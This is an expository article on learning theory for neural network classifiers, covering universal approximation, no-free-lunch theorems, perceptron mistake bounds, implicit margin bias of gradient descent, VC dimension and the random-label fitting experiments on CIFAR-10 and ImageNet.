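# Why neural network classifiers learn from limited data: what is proved, what is unexplained, and what this means for trusting them

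## What a learned classifier is, and the three questions about its learning

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. To build a learned classifier, engineers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure sets the weights using a limited number of correctly labeled examples. One very successful form is the neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple units. Trained networks usually do well on inputs they weren't trained on, but no theory yet explains in general why.

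*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a "mechanics" of learning is on its way, but it calls present understanding primitive and says today's training methods came largely from trial and error.

### A network with 21 weights

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use the toy problem of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three features. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. This gives 2³ = 8 possible bowls, and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible ways to label the full set as tasty or not.

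A perceptron is the simplest unit that could be used for this. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant offset, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no otherwise. With three features, it has four adjustable numbers. A perceptron can only divide the bowls with a single flat cut, so it cannot produce some of the 256 labelings, such as "tasty if hot or bright but not both".

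A multilayer perceptron gets around this by placing several units side by side in a "hidden" layer and feeding their outputs to an output unit. Each hidden unit's output varies continuously with its sum, rather than being a yes or no. A common choice is to output the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. If the oatmeal network has four hidden units, each with three weights and an offset, the hidden layer has 16 numbers. The output unit has four weights and an offset, which brings the total to 21. From here on, offsets count as weights.

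Those 21 weights can produce any of the 256 labelings. If hot, bright and reeking are each coded as 1 and their opposites as 0, a hidden unit with weights 1, 1 and −1 and offset −1 outputs 1 for the hot, bright bowl that doesn't reek and 0 for the other seven. Similar weights single out any other bowl. In any labeling, either the tasty bowls or the untasty ones number at most four, so four hidden units can pick out those bowls and the output unit can turn their outputs into the label.

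Practical networks are larger, but their weights are counted the same way. In the MIT lecture *NN Generalization*, Isola (2024) lists a network that sorts small color photographs into ten classes. It has one hidden layer of 512 units and 1,209,866 weights. That total matches images of 28 by 28 pixels with three color values each, or 2,352 numbers per image, which require 2,353 × 512 weights for the hidden layer and 513 × 10 for the outputs.

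Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the given labels and that responds to small changes in the weights. The training error, the share of mistakes on the training examples, gives poor guidance because a slight change to one weight usually leaves every answer as it was. One standard loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network's output assigns to the right label. This loss is 0.69 for a fifty-fifty guess, 0.01 for a confident right answer (99% on the right label), and 4.6 for a confident wrong one (1% on the right label).

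Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of all weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The procedure repeats this step many times. The "stochastic" version uses only some of the examples in each step, so each step takes less computation. In both versions, the formula uses the training examples but not the inputs the classifier will receive later.

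### Approximation, optimization, generalization

"Why does it work?" is several questions, and an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another. Isola separates them as follows.

- **Approximation:** do any weights exist with which this network computes a good classifier?
- **Optimization:** does gradient descent find weights that fit the training examples?
- **Generalization:** does the fitted classifier also have a low test error, the share of mistakes on fresh examples from the same source?

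Isola's example of a filing cabinet shows that a classifier can trivially succeed at approximation and optimization yet fail completely at generalization. The cabinet holds every training example with its label, and classifying an example means looking up its label. This method makes no mistakes on the training examples but is useless for anything else.

A neural network could behave like the cabinet. Suppose the oatmeal network trains on six labeled bowls. With 21 weights, it is overparameterized, meaning it has more weights than it needs to fit the data. It could fit all six examples perfectly and still give the two remaining bowls any combination of labels. Something other than the fit must therefore determine how it labels those two bowls in practice.

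For networks in general, the classical answer to the approximation question is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for networks with a single hidden layer. Let the input $x$ be a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma$ be a continuous response that approaches 0 for very negative sums and 1 for very positive ones. A network with $N$ hidden units computes

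$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\,\sigma(y_j \cdot x + \theta_j)$$

where $y_j$ and $\theta_j$ are the weights and offset of hidden unit $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is its weight in the output. The theorem: for every continuous function $f$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there are some $N$ and some weights with which $G(x)$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$ for every input. A classifier jumps from one class to the next while $G$ varies continuously, so Cybenko adds a version for classifiers, in which $G$ is allowed to miss on a region of volume at most $\varepsilon$.

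His proof is by contradiction. If these sums could not approximate some continuous function, then by standard results of functional analysis there would be a way to assign positive and negative values to regions of the input space, not zero everywhere, under which every possible hidden unit integrates to zero. But a hidden unit with very large weights is nearly a step function across a flat boundary. The values on one side of any flat boundary would therefore have to total zero, and this is only possible if the assignment is zero everywhere.

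The argument shows that the weights exist but not how to find them, and it puts no limit on $N$ or on the size of the weights. Cybenko focused only on existence, and he suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". A more serious gap for learning is that the theorem takes the right function $f$ as given, while a learner has only a sample of its values. Universality is also not special to neural networks, since Fourier series have it too. If anything, it makes generalization more puzzling, because a network that can come close to any function can come close to every bad way of filling in the values between the training examples.

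In general, much less is known about optimization. A single perceptron has a training rule that provably finds suitable weights whenever they exist. The loss of a multilayer network is a complicated function of all its weights, and training that reduces the loss step by step could in principle get stuck at a high value. In practice it usually reaches a low one, and Simon and colleagues say it is still unclear why.

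### No free lunch

Without assumptions about the data, no learning method can be proved to generalize well on every problem. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, and the oatmeal problem is enough to show why.

Suppose none of the six bowls in the training sample were tasty. Each of the two remaining bowls could be tasty or not, so there are four possibilities. Any prediction for the two bowls is entirely right in one case, half right in two and entirely wrong in one, so its average error is 1/2. A learner that extends the pattern by predicting "not tasty" therefore has the same average error as one that predicts "tasty". Wolpert's theorem generalizes this result. Every learner is right on 50% of the inputs outside its training sample, averaged uniformly over all possible problems with two classes.

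Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the usual reading of this result, on which all learning algorithms are equivalent, claims far too much. Averaging uniformly over all labelings amounts to assuming that the labels of unseen inputs are coin flips whatever the sample looked like, and under that assumption learning is impossible. Wolpert held that anyone who rejects the uniform average must justify doing so, and they reply that he must justify using it. A weaker statement holds without any average. For any procedure that maps data to a classifier, there is some situation in which it does badly while another procedure does well. Every such procedure therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some ways of going beyond the data over others, and it succeeds only where that preference suits the problem.

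So any explanation of why networks generalize has to involve the data as well as the network. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that real data have the kind of structure this requires. It measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits. Random strings almost never have short programs. The chance that a random string has one at least 100 bits shorter than itself is below one in 10²⁹. A classifier can be used to compress labels, because storing a label takes about −log₂ *p* bits if the classifier gives the right label probability *p*. If the bits needed to store all the labels this way, plus those needed to describe the classifier, total well below the number needed to list the labels outright, the labels were not random.

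Goldblum and colleagues did this with multilayer perceptrons on tables of data and with convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on standard collections of small photographs. In most cases the labels compressed well. They also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to convolutional networks. The networks still favored the correct labels over random ones, so the preference that suits photographs apparently suits much other data too.

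The two papers draw different conclusions. Goldblum and colleagues appeal to a general fact about the world, that the problems people care about share a simple structure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that such a general assumption is needed or even meaningful, and would justify a learning method only relative to the assumptions its user makes in each application. The first view is more useful for understanding why networks work, but it is not yet an explanation. The compression result comes from a network that had already been trained successfully. It shows that the labels had some structure the network could use, but not what that structure was or why gradient descent found it.

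### Measuring generalization and explaining it

Finding out *whether* a particular network generalizes is easy by comparison. Set aside *n* labeled examples from the same source, keep them out of training entirely, and count the mistakes of the finished network on them. Each example is then like one toss of a biased coin whose chance of "mistake" is the network's true error. A standard inequality for averages of independent tosses, due to Wassily Hoeffding, limits how far the count can stray. With probability at least 1 − δ,

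$$|\text{true error} - \text{measured error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the right-hand side is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If a network misclassifies 5% of the test examples, its true error is between about 3.6% and 6.4% at that confidence level. A smaller margin takes many more examples, about 1.8 million for a tenth of a percentage point.

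The formula does not include the number of weights or anything else about the network. The guarantee is therefore the same for 21 weights as for a billion, and it also applies to predictors that are not networks. Isola gives the example of Paul, an octopus that picked the winners of football matches, as a model that nobody should trust. The formula covers Paul too, but its margin for a run of eight matches is 48 percentage points. Even that guarantee requires that someone chose Paul before the run began, so it does not apply if he was chosen because the run made him famous.

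The same condition keeps anyone from using the training examples as the test. Gradient descent chose the weights *because* they do well on those examples. There are bounds that allow for such a choice, and Goldblum and colleagues use a simple one. Before looking at the data, assign each possible classifier *h* a share *P*(*h*) of a total of 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of whichever *h* the training selects then exceeds its training error by at most

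$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is now the number of training examples. If there is only one candidate, *P*(*h*) is 1, the first term vanishes, and what remains is the held-out guarantee in its one-sided form. With many candidates each share is small and the margin grows. Whether a bound of this kind can be of any use for a network with a million weights depends on finding shares that favor the classifiers which training actually produces.

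A held-out test is a limited basis for trust. It covers only inputs from the same source as the test examples, and it can be run only after the network has been trained. Someone who has tested a hundred networks and found them all accurate still has no reason to expect the next one to succeed on a new kind of task, except the assumption that the pattern will continue.

An explanation would supply that reason. A theory should meet the demanding standard of predicting, before training, whether a classifier will have a low test error, given the task, the number of examples and the architecture (the network's arrangement of units and layers). A more modest goal is to find a measure of a trained network's complexity that reliably separates networks that generalize from those that do not. Isola considers several candidates, including the number of weights, and concludes that the choice of measure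 is an open question for deep learning. Two years later, Simon and colleagues still list it as an open problem.

How a neural network learns is hard to explain because the process is complex, even though anyone who trains a network can inspect all of it. Simon and colleagues stress that experimenters can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value, that the rule for updating the weights is known exactly because people wrote it, and that every training example is open to inspection. Few sciences have such complete access to what they study. But all the weights change together, each change depends on the others in a nonlinear way, and nobody has a simple description of what natural images or texts are like. Someone could print out all 1,209,866 weights of Isola's photograph classifier and still not understand why it classifies a new picture correctly.

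Scaling laws are a fair test of current theory. As networks and data sets grow, the loss tends to fall smoothly as a power of their size, and engineers already use this pattern to plan how they spend their computing budget. They find the exponent, which determines how fast the loss falls, by fitting a curve to the results of training runs. Many theories offer a reason for the power law, but according to Simon and colleagues, none can yet predict the exponent in advance across realistic settings.

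## The single-layer perceptron, whose learning is proved

For a single perceptron, mathematicians have answered both the optimization and generalization questions, and each proof fits on a page. Both proofs depend on one assumption about the data, that a flat boundary separates the two classes with a gap on each side.

Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in 1957, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. His learning rule is still studied, but early press coverage overstated what the machine would do. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that a press conference in 1958 led the New York Times to report that the machine would be able to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence".

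### Rosenblatt's rule

The two labels are *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and *x* is the list of numbers that describes an input. If every input gets one extra entry fixed at 1, the offset becomes an ordinary weight. The perceptron's answer is then the sign of its score *w*·*x*, where *w* is the list of weights. The answer is right when *y*(*w*·*x*) is positive, so a score of zero counts as a mistake.

Training starts with all weights at zero and goes through the examples one at a time. After a right answer nothing changes. After a mistake, the rule adds the input to the weights if the label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1:

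$$w \leftarrow w + y\,x$$

This raises *y*(*w*·*x*) for that example by the squared length of *x*, which moves the score toward the correct answer. But it also shifts the scores of the other examples and can turn right answers into wrong ones, so it isn't obvious that the corrections ever stop.

Take two examples without an offset, (1, 2) with label +1 and (2, 1) with label −1.

| Example | Weights before | Score | Answer | Weights after |
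|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), label +1 | (0, 0) | 0 | mistake | (1, 2) |
| (2, 1), label −1 | (1, 2) | 4 | mistake | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 2), label +1 | (−1, 1) | 1 | right | (−1, 1) |
| (2, 1), label −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | right | (−1, 1) |

After two mistakes the weights are right on both examples, and training is over.

### Why the corrections stop

H. D. Block and Albert Novikoff each proved in the early 1960s that the corrections always stop if the data are separable. The short proof comes from Novikoff's *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, a technical report for the Office of Naval Research. *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm* (Freund and Schapire, 1998) gives it in the form used here.

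Let *R* be the length of the longest input. Suppose some list of weights *u*, of length 1, satisfies *y*(*u*·*x*) ≥ γ for every example, where γ is positive. Every example then lies on the correct side of the boundary *u*·*x* = 0 and at least γ from it. The largest γ that any *u* achieves is the margin of the data. The theorem is that the perceptron makes at most (*R*/γ)² mistakes, whatever order the examples come in and however often they are repeated.

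The proof tracks two quantities. The first is *w*·*u*, which measures progress toward the solution *u*. Each mistake adds *yx* to *w*, so *w*·*u* grows by *y*(*u*·*x*), which is at least γ. After *k* mistakes, *w*·*u* is therefore at least *k*γ.

The other quantity is the length of *w*. A correction changes its square to

$$\|w + yx\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + 2y(w\cdot x) + \|x\|^2.$$

The middle term is zero or negative, because the rule corrects the weights only when *y*(*w*·*x*) ≤ 0. The last term is at most *R*². So after *k* mistakes the squared length is at most *kR*², and the length is at most √*k* · *R*.

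Since *u* has length 1, *w*·*u* cannot exceed the length of *w*. Putting the two estimates together gives

$$k\gamma \;\le\; w\cdot u \;\le\; \|w\| \;\le\; \sqrt{k}\,R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

Progress grows in proportion to the number of mistakes, while the length grows only as the square root of that number. These two facts would contradict each other beyond (*R*/γ)² mistakes, so the perceptron cannot make more than that.

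In the worked example both inputs have squared length 5, so *R*² = 5. The best *u* is (−1, 1)/√2, which puts each example at distance 1/√2, so γ² = 1/2. The bound is therefore 5 ÷ (1/2) = 10 mistakes, and the perceptron made two. Most of the gap comes from the middle term. It was −8 at the second mistake, so the squared length of the weight vector fell from 5 to 2, whereas the proof allows for a rise to 10.

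Real data often can't be separated, and Freund and Schapire extend the theorem to that case. For any *u* of length 1 and any γ > 0, each example has a shortfall, the amount by which *y*(*u*·*x*) falls below γ, or zero if it doesn't. The perceptron makes at most ((*R* + *D*)/γ)² mistakes, where *D* is the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls. Their proof gives each example an extra input entry of its own, which makes the data separable without changing any of the perceptron's predictions. If a single label is flipped in a long stream of copies of the two examples above, *D* is √2 and the bound rises from 10 to 26. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, derive similar bounds for a family of ways to measure the shortfall. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) derives a bound of 2(*R*/γ)² for separable data with more than two classes,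 where the perceptron has one list of weights per class and the definition of γ is adapted accordingly.

### From mistakes to test error

The theorem covers only the training examples. In a 1974 book, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published an argument that extends it to new examples. The argument is probably about ten years older than the book.

If we draw *n* + 1 examples independently from the same source, we can imagine *n* + 1 experiments that each leave out a different example. In each experiment, the perceptron trains on the other *n* examples until it makes no more mistakes on them, then classifies the one left out. Because the examples are interchangeable, the chance of an error is the same in every experiment, and it equals the expected test error after training on *n* examples.

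Now compare these experiments with a single run on all *n* + 1 examples. If that run never made a mistake on a particular example, the example never changed the weights. Leaving it out would have led to exactly the same final weights, and those classify it correctly. An experiment can therefore fail only if its missing example caused a mistake in the full run, and at most (*R*/γ)² examples did. Hence

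$$\text{expected test error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n+1}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over samples of *n* + 1 examples. If (*R*/γ)² is at most 100, then 9,999 training examples guarantee an expected test error of at most 1%.

Neither bound contains the number of weights, so a perceptron with a million weights gets the same guarantee as one with two if *R*/γ is the same. A classifier with more weights than examples can therefore be proved to generalize. But the number of weights can still affect the bounds through *R*. Suppose that each input has *d* entries, each +1 or −1, and that the label equals the first entry. Over all such inputs, γ is 1 and *R* is √*d*, so the bound on mistakes is *d*. It grows with *d* because the irrelevant entries make the inputs longer without increasing the margin.

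The assumption of a wide margin is also why the no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict this guarantee. If coin flips decided the labels of unseen inputs, no linear boundary would keep separating the classes as the sample grew, so the assumption rules such problems out. Anyone relying on the bound needs some reason to believe the assumption holds for their task.

The bound limits an average over samples, so the error from a particular sample can exceed it. Mohri and Rostamizadeh give a version that holds with high probability for one of the lists of weights that the perceptron passes through in a single run, chosen by its record on the later examples. This version adds a term of 6√(ln(2(*n*+1)/δ)/*n*). At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the term is about 22 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 2.5 for a million. The theoretical guarantee is much looser than a held-out test of 10,000 examples,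 which estimates the error to within 1.4 points, but it is available before training.

Even for the single-layer perceptron, the theory doesn't predict everything that happens in practice. Freund and Schapire studied a "voted" perceptron, which keeps every list of weights that occurs during training and gives each a vote in proportion to how many examples it went through unchanged. They proved an error bound for a single pass through the data that is nearly the same as Vapnik and Chervonenkis's. Both bounds grow with the number of mistakes, and further passes usually add mistakes, which suggested that stopping after one pass might be better. But more passes gave better results on images of handwritten digits, and Freund and Schapire had no theoretical explanation for the improvement.

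### Which separating line gradient descent finds

When the data are separable, many lines separate them, and the perceptron stops at the first one it reaches. Suppose it is trained on (3, 0) with label +1 and then (−1, −2) with label −1. Its first mistake sets the weights to (3, 0), which classify both examples correctly, so it stops with the vertical axis as its boundary. That line is 1 from the second example, while the best line through the origin is 3/√2, or about 2.12, from both. The test-error bound still holds for the poorer line, because γ in the bound is the best margin available, not the margin of the line found. However, a wider margin seems to help somewhat. On the digits, the voted perceptron came close to a classifier built to maximize the margin but did not match it.

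Gradient descent turns out to favor the widest margin without anyone asking for it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for a single layer trained on the logistic loss, ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>), where *m* is *y*(*w*·*x*). This is the −ln *p* loss of the previous section with the score turned into a probability. On separable data it has no minimum. Once every *m* is positive, doubling the weights doubles every *m* and lowers every loss, so the weights grow forever. The answers depend only on the direction of *w*, and Soudry and colleagues worked out where the direction goes:

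$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

Here *t* is the number of steps, $\hat{w}$ points in the maximum-margin direction, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all data sets, so it matters less and less as *t* grows.

This happens because examples near the boundary affect the weights far more than distant ones. When *m* is large, the logistic loss pulls on the weights in proportion to *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>, so an example with *m* = 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with *m* = 20. The ratio grows with the weights, until only the examples nearest the boundary have any influence. Their combined pull turns the boundary until it is as far from them as possible, which defines the maximum-margin line. Training therefore favors this line over others that fit the data equally well, even though the loss contains no term for the margin. Such a preference, which comes from the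 training procedure, is called an implicit bias.

The drift is extremely slow. The training loss falls like 1/*t*, but the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only like 1/ln *t*, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. A computer that takes a million steps per second completes its first million in one second. Halving the remaining gap takes a total of 10¹² steps, or about 12 days, and halving it again takes 10²⁴ steps, or more than 30 billion years.

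If the maximum-margin line misclassifies even one held-out example, the growing weights keep increasing the classifier's confidence in that wrong answer, and the held-out loss rises like ln *t*. This can mislead people who watch a training run, because the line itself may be getting better. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

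| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The loss clearly rose while the error fell, but the evidence for a slow gain in margin is weaker. Held-out error improved almost entirely before epoch 400, while the network was still making a few training mistakes. The last 3,600 epochs improved it by 0.2 points, in a single run. The theorem also doesn't cover this network, because all its layers were changing at once.

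The result also depends on the training method. The starting point and step size of gradient descent do not affect the limit, as long as the steps are small enough for training to converge. This independence does not hold for the squared loss. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step separately for each weight, did not approach the maximum-margin line in a two-dimensional test with two million epochs. If the offset is treated as an extra weight, as above, gradient descent maximizes the margin for the extended inputs, which can give a different line from the one with the widest margin for the original inputs.

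### Margins in deeper networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks with many layers. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by *c* multiplies its output by *c*<sup>*L*</sup> for some fixed *L*. This holds for networks that have no offsets and whose units output their sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, with *L* equal to the number of layers. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind makes its output eight times as large but doesn't change any of its answers.

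To compare networks whose weights differ in size, Lyu and Li take the smallest value of *y* times the output over the training examples and divide it by the length of the weight list raised to the power *L*. They call the result the normalized margin. It is computed from outputs and is not a distance between inputs, but in fully connected networks of this kind it gives a lower limit on the distance from each training example to the boundary. They proved that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases again, and the loss goes to zero.

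For the logistic loss, summed over the examples, "low enough" means below ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss of a single fifty-fifty guess. Below this threshold, every training example must already be classified correctly. The theorem therefore assumes that optimization has succeeded and doesn't explain why it succeeds.

The end point is also less definite for deep networks than for a single layer. Lyu and Li show that any direction the weights settle into satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for the problem of maximizing the margin. For a single layer, only the best solutions satisfy these conditions, but for deep networks, others can too. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent ends up at a margin smaller than the best one. Soudry and colleagues add that a preference for some weights over others doesn't readily translate into a preference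 among the functions the network computes.

The proof does not cover networks with offsets, though most networks have them. For units that switch sharply at zero, it also covers only an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In Lyu and Li's experiments on handwritten digits, the normalized margin rose in networks with offsets too, but slowly. When they lengthened the steps as the loss fell, the margin rose several times higher within 10,000 epochs, and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent.

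### XOR, and where the proof breaks

The convergence theorem applies only where a single cut can do the job, and it is easy to find a problem where none can. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It is the pattern "hot or bright but not both" from the oatmeal problem. With weights *a* and *b* and offset *c*, a perceptron that computed it would need

$$c \le 0,\qquad a + c > 0,\qquad b + c > 0,\qquad a + b + c \le 0.$$

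Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0, and adding the outer two gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both, so Rosenblatt's rule would never stop correcting the weights.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote their 1969 book *Perceptrons* about such limits, including parity on many inputs. The book is often blamed for ending the first wave of research on neural networks. In the 1988 edition, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* quotes, they replied that progress had all but stopped before the book came out because the field had too little basic theory.

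The perceptron can learn XOR, and the theorem still applies, if the product of the two inputs is added as a third input. The weights (2, 2, −4) with offset −1 then give the correct score, +1 or −1, in all four cases. For these extended inputs *R* is 2 and γ is 1/5, so Rosenblatt's rule makes at most 100 mistakes. Freund and Schapire did the same on a large scale for their digits, using a kernel function to avoid computing the added entries one by one. For the photographs in Isola's lecture, which have 2,352 numbers each, including all squares and pairwise products would give about 2.8 million inputs, and neither bound gets worse as long as *R*/γ stays small. But someone has to choose in advance what kind of inputs to add.

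A hidden layer can learn its own features. Two hidden units are enough for XOR, with outputs max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), output weights 1 and −2, and offset −1/2. Rosenblatt's rule can't train these hidden units because it requires the correct output for each unit it adjusts, and the labels give that only for the output unit. The natural replacement is to add *y* times the gradient of the score to the weights after each mistake. For a single perceptron, the gradient of *w*·*x* is *x*, so this is the same as Rosenblatt's rule. Going through the proof with the new rule shows which steps still hold.

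A network with hidden units has to start training from weights that are not all zero. If they were all zero, the hidden units would output zero and have no effect on the network's output, so training would only ever change the output's offset.

The progress step fails for a deeper reason. It relied on every correction moving *w* toward one fixed solution *u*. But in a network, swapping the two hidden units of the XOR solution gives a second list of weights that computes the same function, and a correction toward one list may lead away from the other. The midpoint of two solutions is always a solution for a single perceptron, but not for this network. Halfway between the two lists, both hidden units output max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1/2) and both output weights are −1/2. The score is then negative for every input, so the network does not compute XOR.

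Only part of the length estimate carries over to a homogeneous network. The middle term of the expansion is still zero or negative at a mistake, because the inner product of the weights with the gradient of the score is *L* times the score. But the last term is now the squared length of the gradient, which depends on the current weights as well as the input, and no fixed *R* bounds it.

The leave-one-out argument also applies to neural networks, provided that training starts from fixed weights, takes the examples in a fixed order, changes the weights only after mistakes, and ends with every training example classified correctly. Ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss doesn't meet these conditions, because every example changes the weights at every step. When the conditions do hold, the expected test error is at most the average of *M*, divided by *n* + 1, where *M* is the number of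 examples that ever caused a mistake. To make this bound useful for networks, we still need a limit on *M*, and the architecture alone cannot guarantee one. If the labels are coin flips, the expected test error is 1/2 whatever the network does, so *M* must average at least half of *n* + 1. Any useful limit must therefore depend on some property of the data, as the perceptron's limit depends on the margin.

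## Networks that fit random labels

The leave-one-out argument bounds a network's error only when combined with some fact about the data. Classical learning theory explains generalization without such a fact, by the limits on the set of functions a learner can choose from. In 2016, an experiment with random labels showed that this explanation fails for ordinary neural networks.

### The classical account

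A hypothesis class is the set of all functions that a learner could return. For a neural network, it contains every function the network can compute with some setting of its weights.

The held-out guarantee does not cover training error, because training picks a function for doing well on the sample. The classical remedy is to prove something about all the functions in the class at once. A class $\mathcal{H}$ has the uniform convergence property if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size beyond which, whatever the source of the data,

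$$\Pr\Big[\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,|\text{true error}(h)-\text{training error}(h)|\le\varepsilon\,\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

When this holds, every function in the class has a training error close to its true error, so it doesn't matter how the function was selected during training.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class of yes-or-no classifiers has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. In the oatmeal problem, a perceptron shatters the four bowls that have at most one of the features hot, bright and reeking. The offset determines the answer for the bowl with none of them, and each weight then determines the answer for one of the other three bowls. It shatters no set of five, so the perceptron's VC dimension is 4. The network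 with 21 weights shatters all eight bowls, so its VC dimension on this problem is 8.

For a class of VC dimension *d*, a sample of *C*(*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples is enough, where *C* is a fixed constant. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the examples far outnumber the VC dimension. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, but in general the number of parameters is not a reliable substitute for the VC dimension. For example, the class of functions sin(α*x*) has one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*).

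Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the inputs actually at hand. Give each training input *x*ᵢ a coin-flip label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average the agreement over all the possible flips:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{H})=\frac{1}{n}\;\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big(\sigma_1 h(x_1)+\sigma_2 h(x_2)+\dots+\sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big]$$

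If every *h* answers +1 or −1, the agreement is 1 minus twice the share of mistakes. A class with only one function has complexity 0, and a class that can fit every labeling has complexity 1. On the four bowls that don't reek, a perceptron can fit 14 of the 16 labelings exactly. On the other two, XOR and its opposite, its best attempt gets one bowl wrong, for an agreement of 1/2. Its complexity on these bowls is (14 × 1 + 2 × 1/2)/16 = 15/16.

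The resulting bound holds for every *h* in the class with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{true error}(h)\;\le\;\text{training error}(h)+\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{H})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At a complexity of 1, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it permits an error of 100% and so gives no information.

### The experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how well standard networks fit labels that carry no information. Their main data set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. They used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, along with multilayer perceptrons that had one or three hidden layers of 512 units. The perceptron with one hidden layer has 1,209,866 weights, the same number as the one in Isola's lecture.

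They trained networks by stochastic gradient descent on the original data and on altered copies:

- **Partially corrupted labels:** with probability *p*, a random class replaces an image's label.
- **Random labels:** a random class replaces every label.
- **Shuffled pixels:** the same rearrangement of pixels applies to every image.
- **Random pixels:** each image gets its own rearrangement.
- **Gaussian noise:** random numbers with the mean and variance of the real images replace the pixels.

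The networks could fit all these copies without any change to the training settings. The table gives the accuracy, or share of right answers, of networks trained without any of the usual aids to generalization. Guessing is right 10% of the time. On the true labels, every network reached a training accuracy of 100%.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
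|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

(Batch normalization rescales the outputs of each layer during training.)

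Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly. Noise images with random labels were easier to fit than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because photographs of the same kind of object look alike and are harder to tell apart. With partially corrupted labels, the networks always fitted the training set perfectly, but the test error rose steadily toward 90% as *p* increased. Evidently a network can learn the pattern that remains in the labels and memorize the wrong labels in the same run.

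ImageNet is a much larger collection, with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. On random labels, a full-sized network called Inception V3 reached a training accuracy of 95.20%, although nobody had tuned the settings for this task. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing. The same network reached a test accuracy of 59.80% when trained on the true labels.

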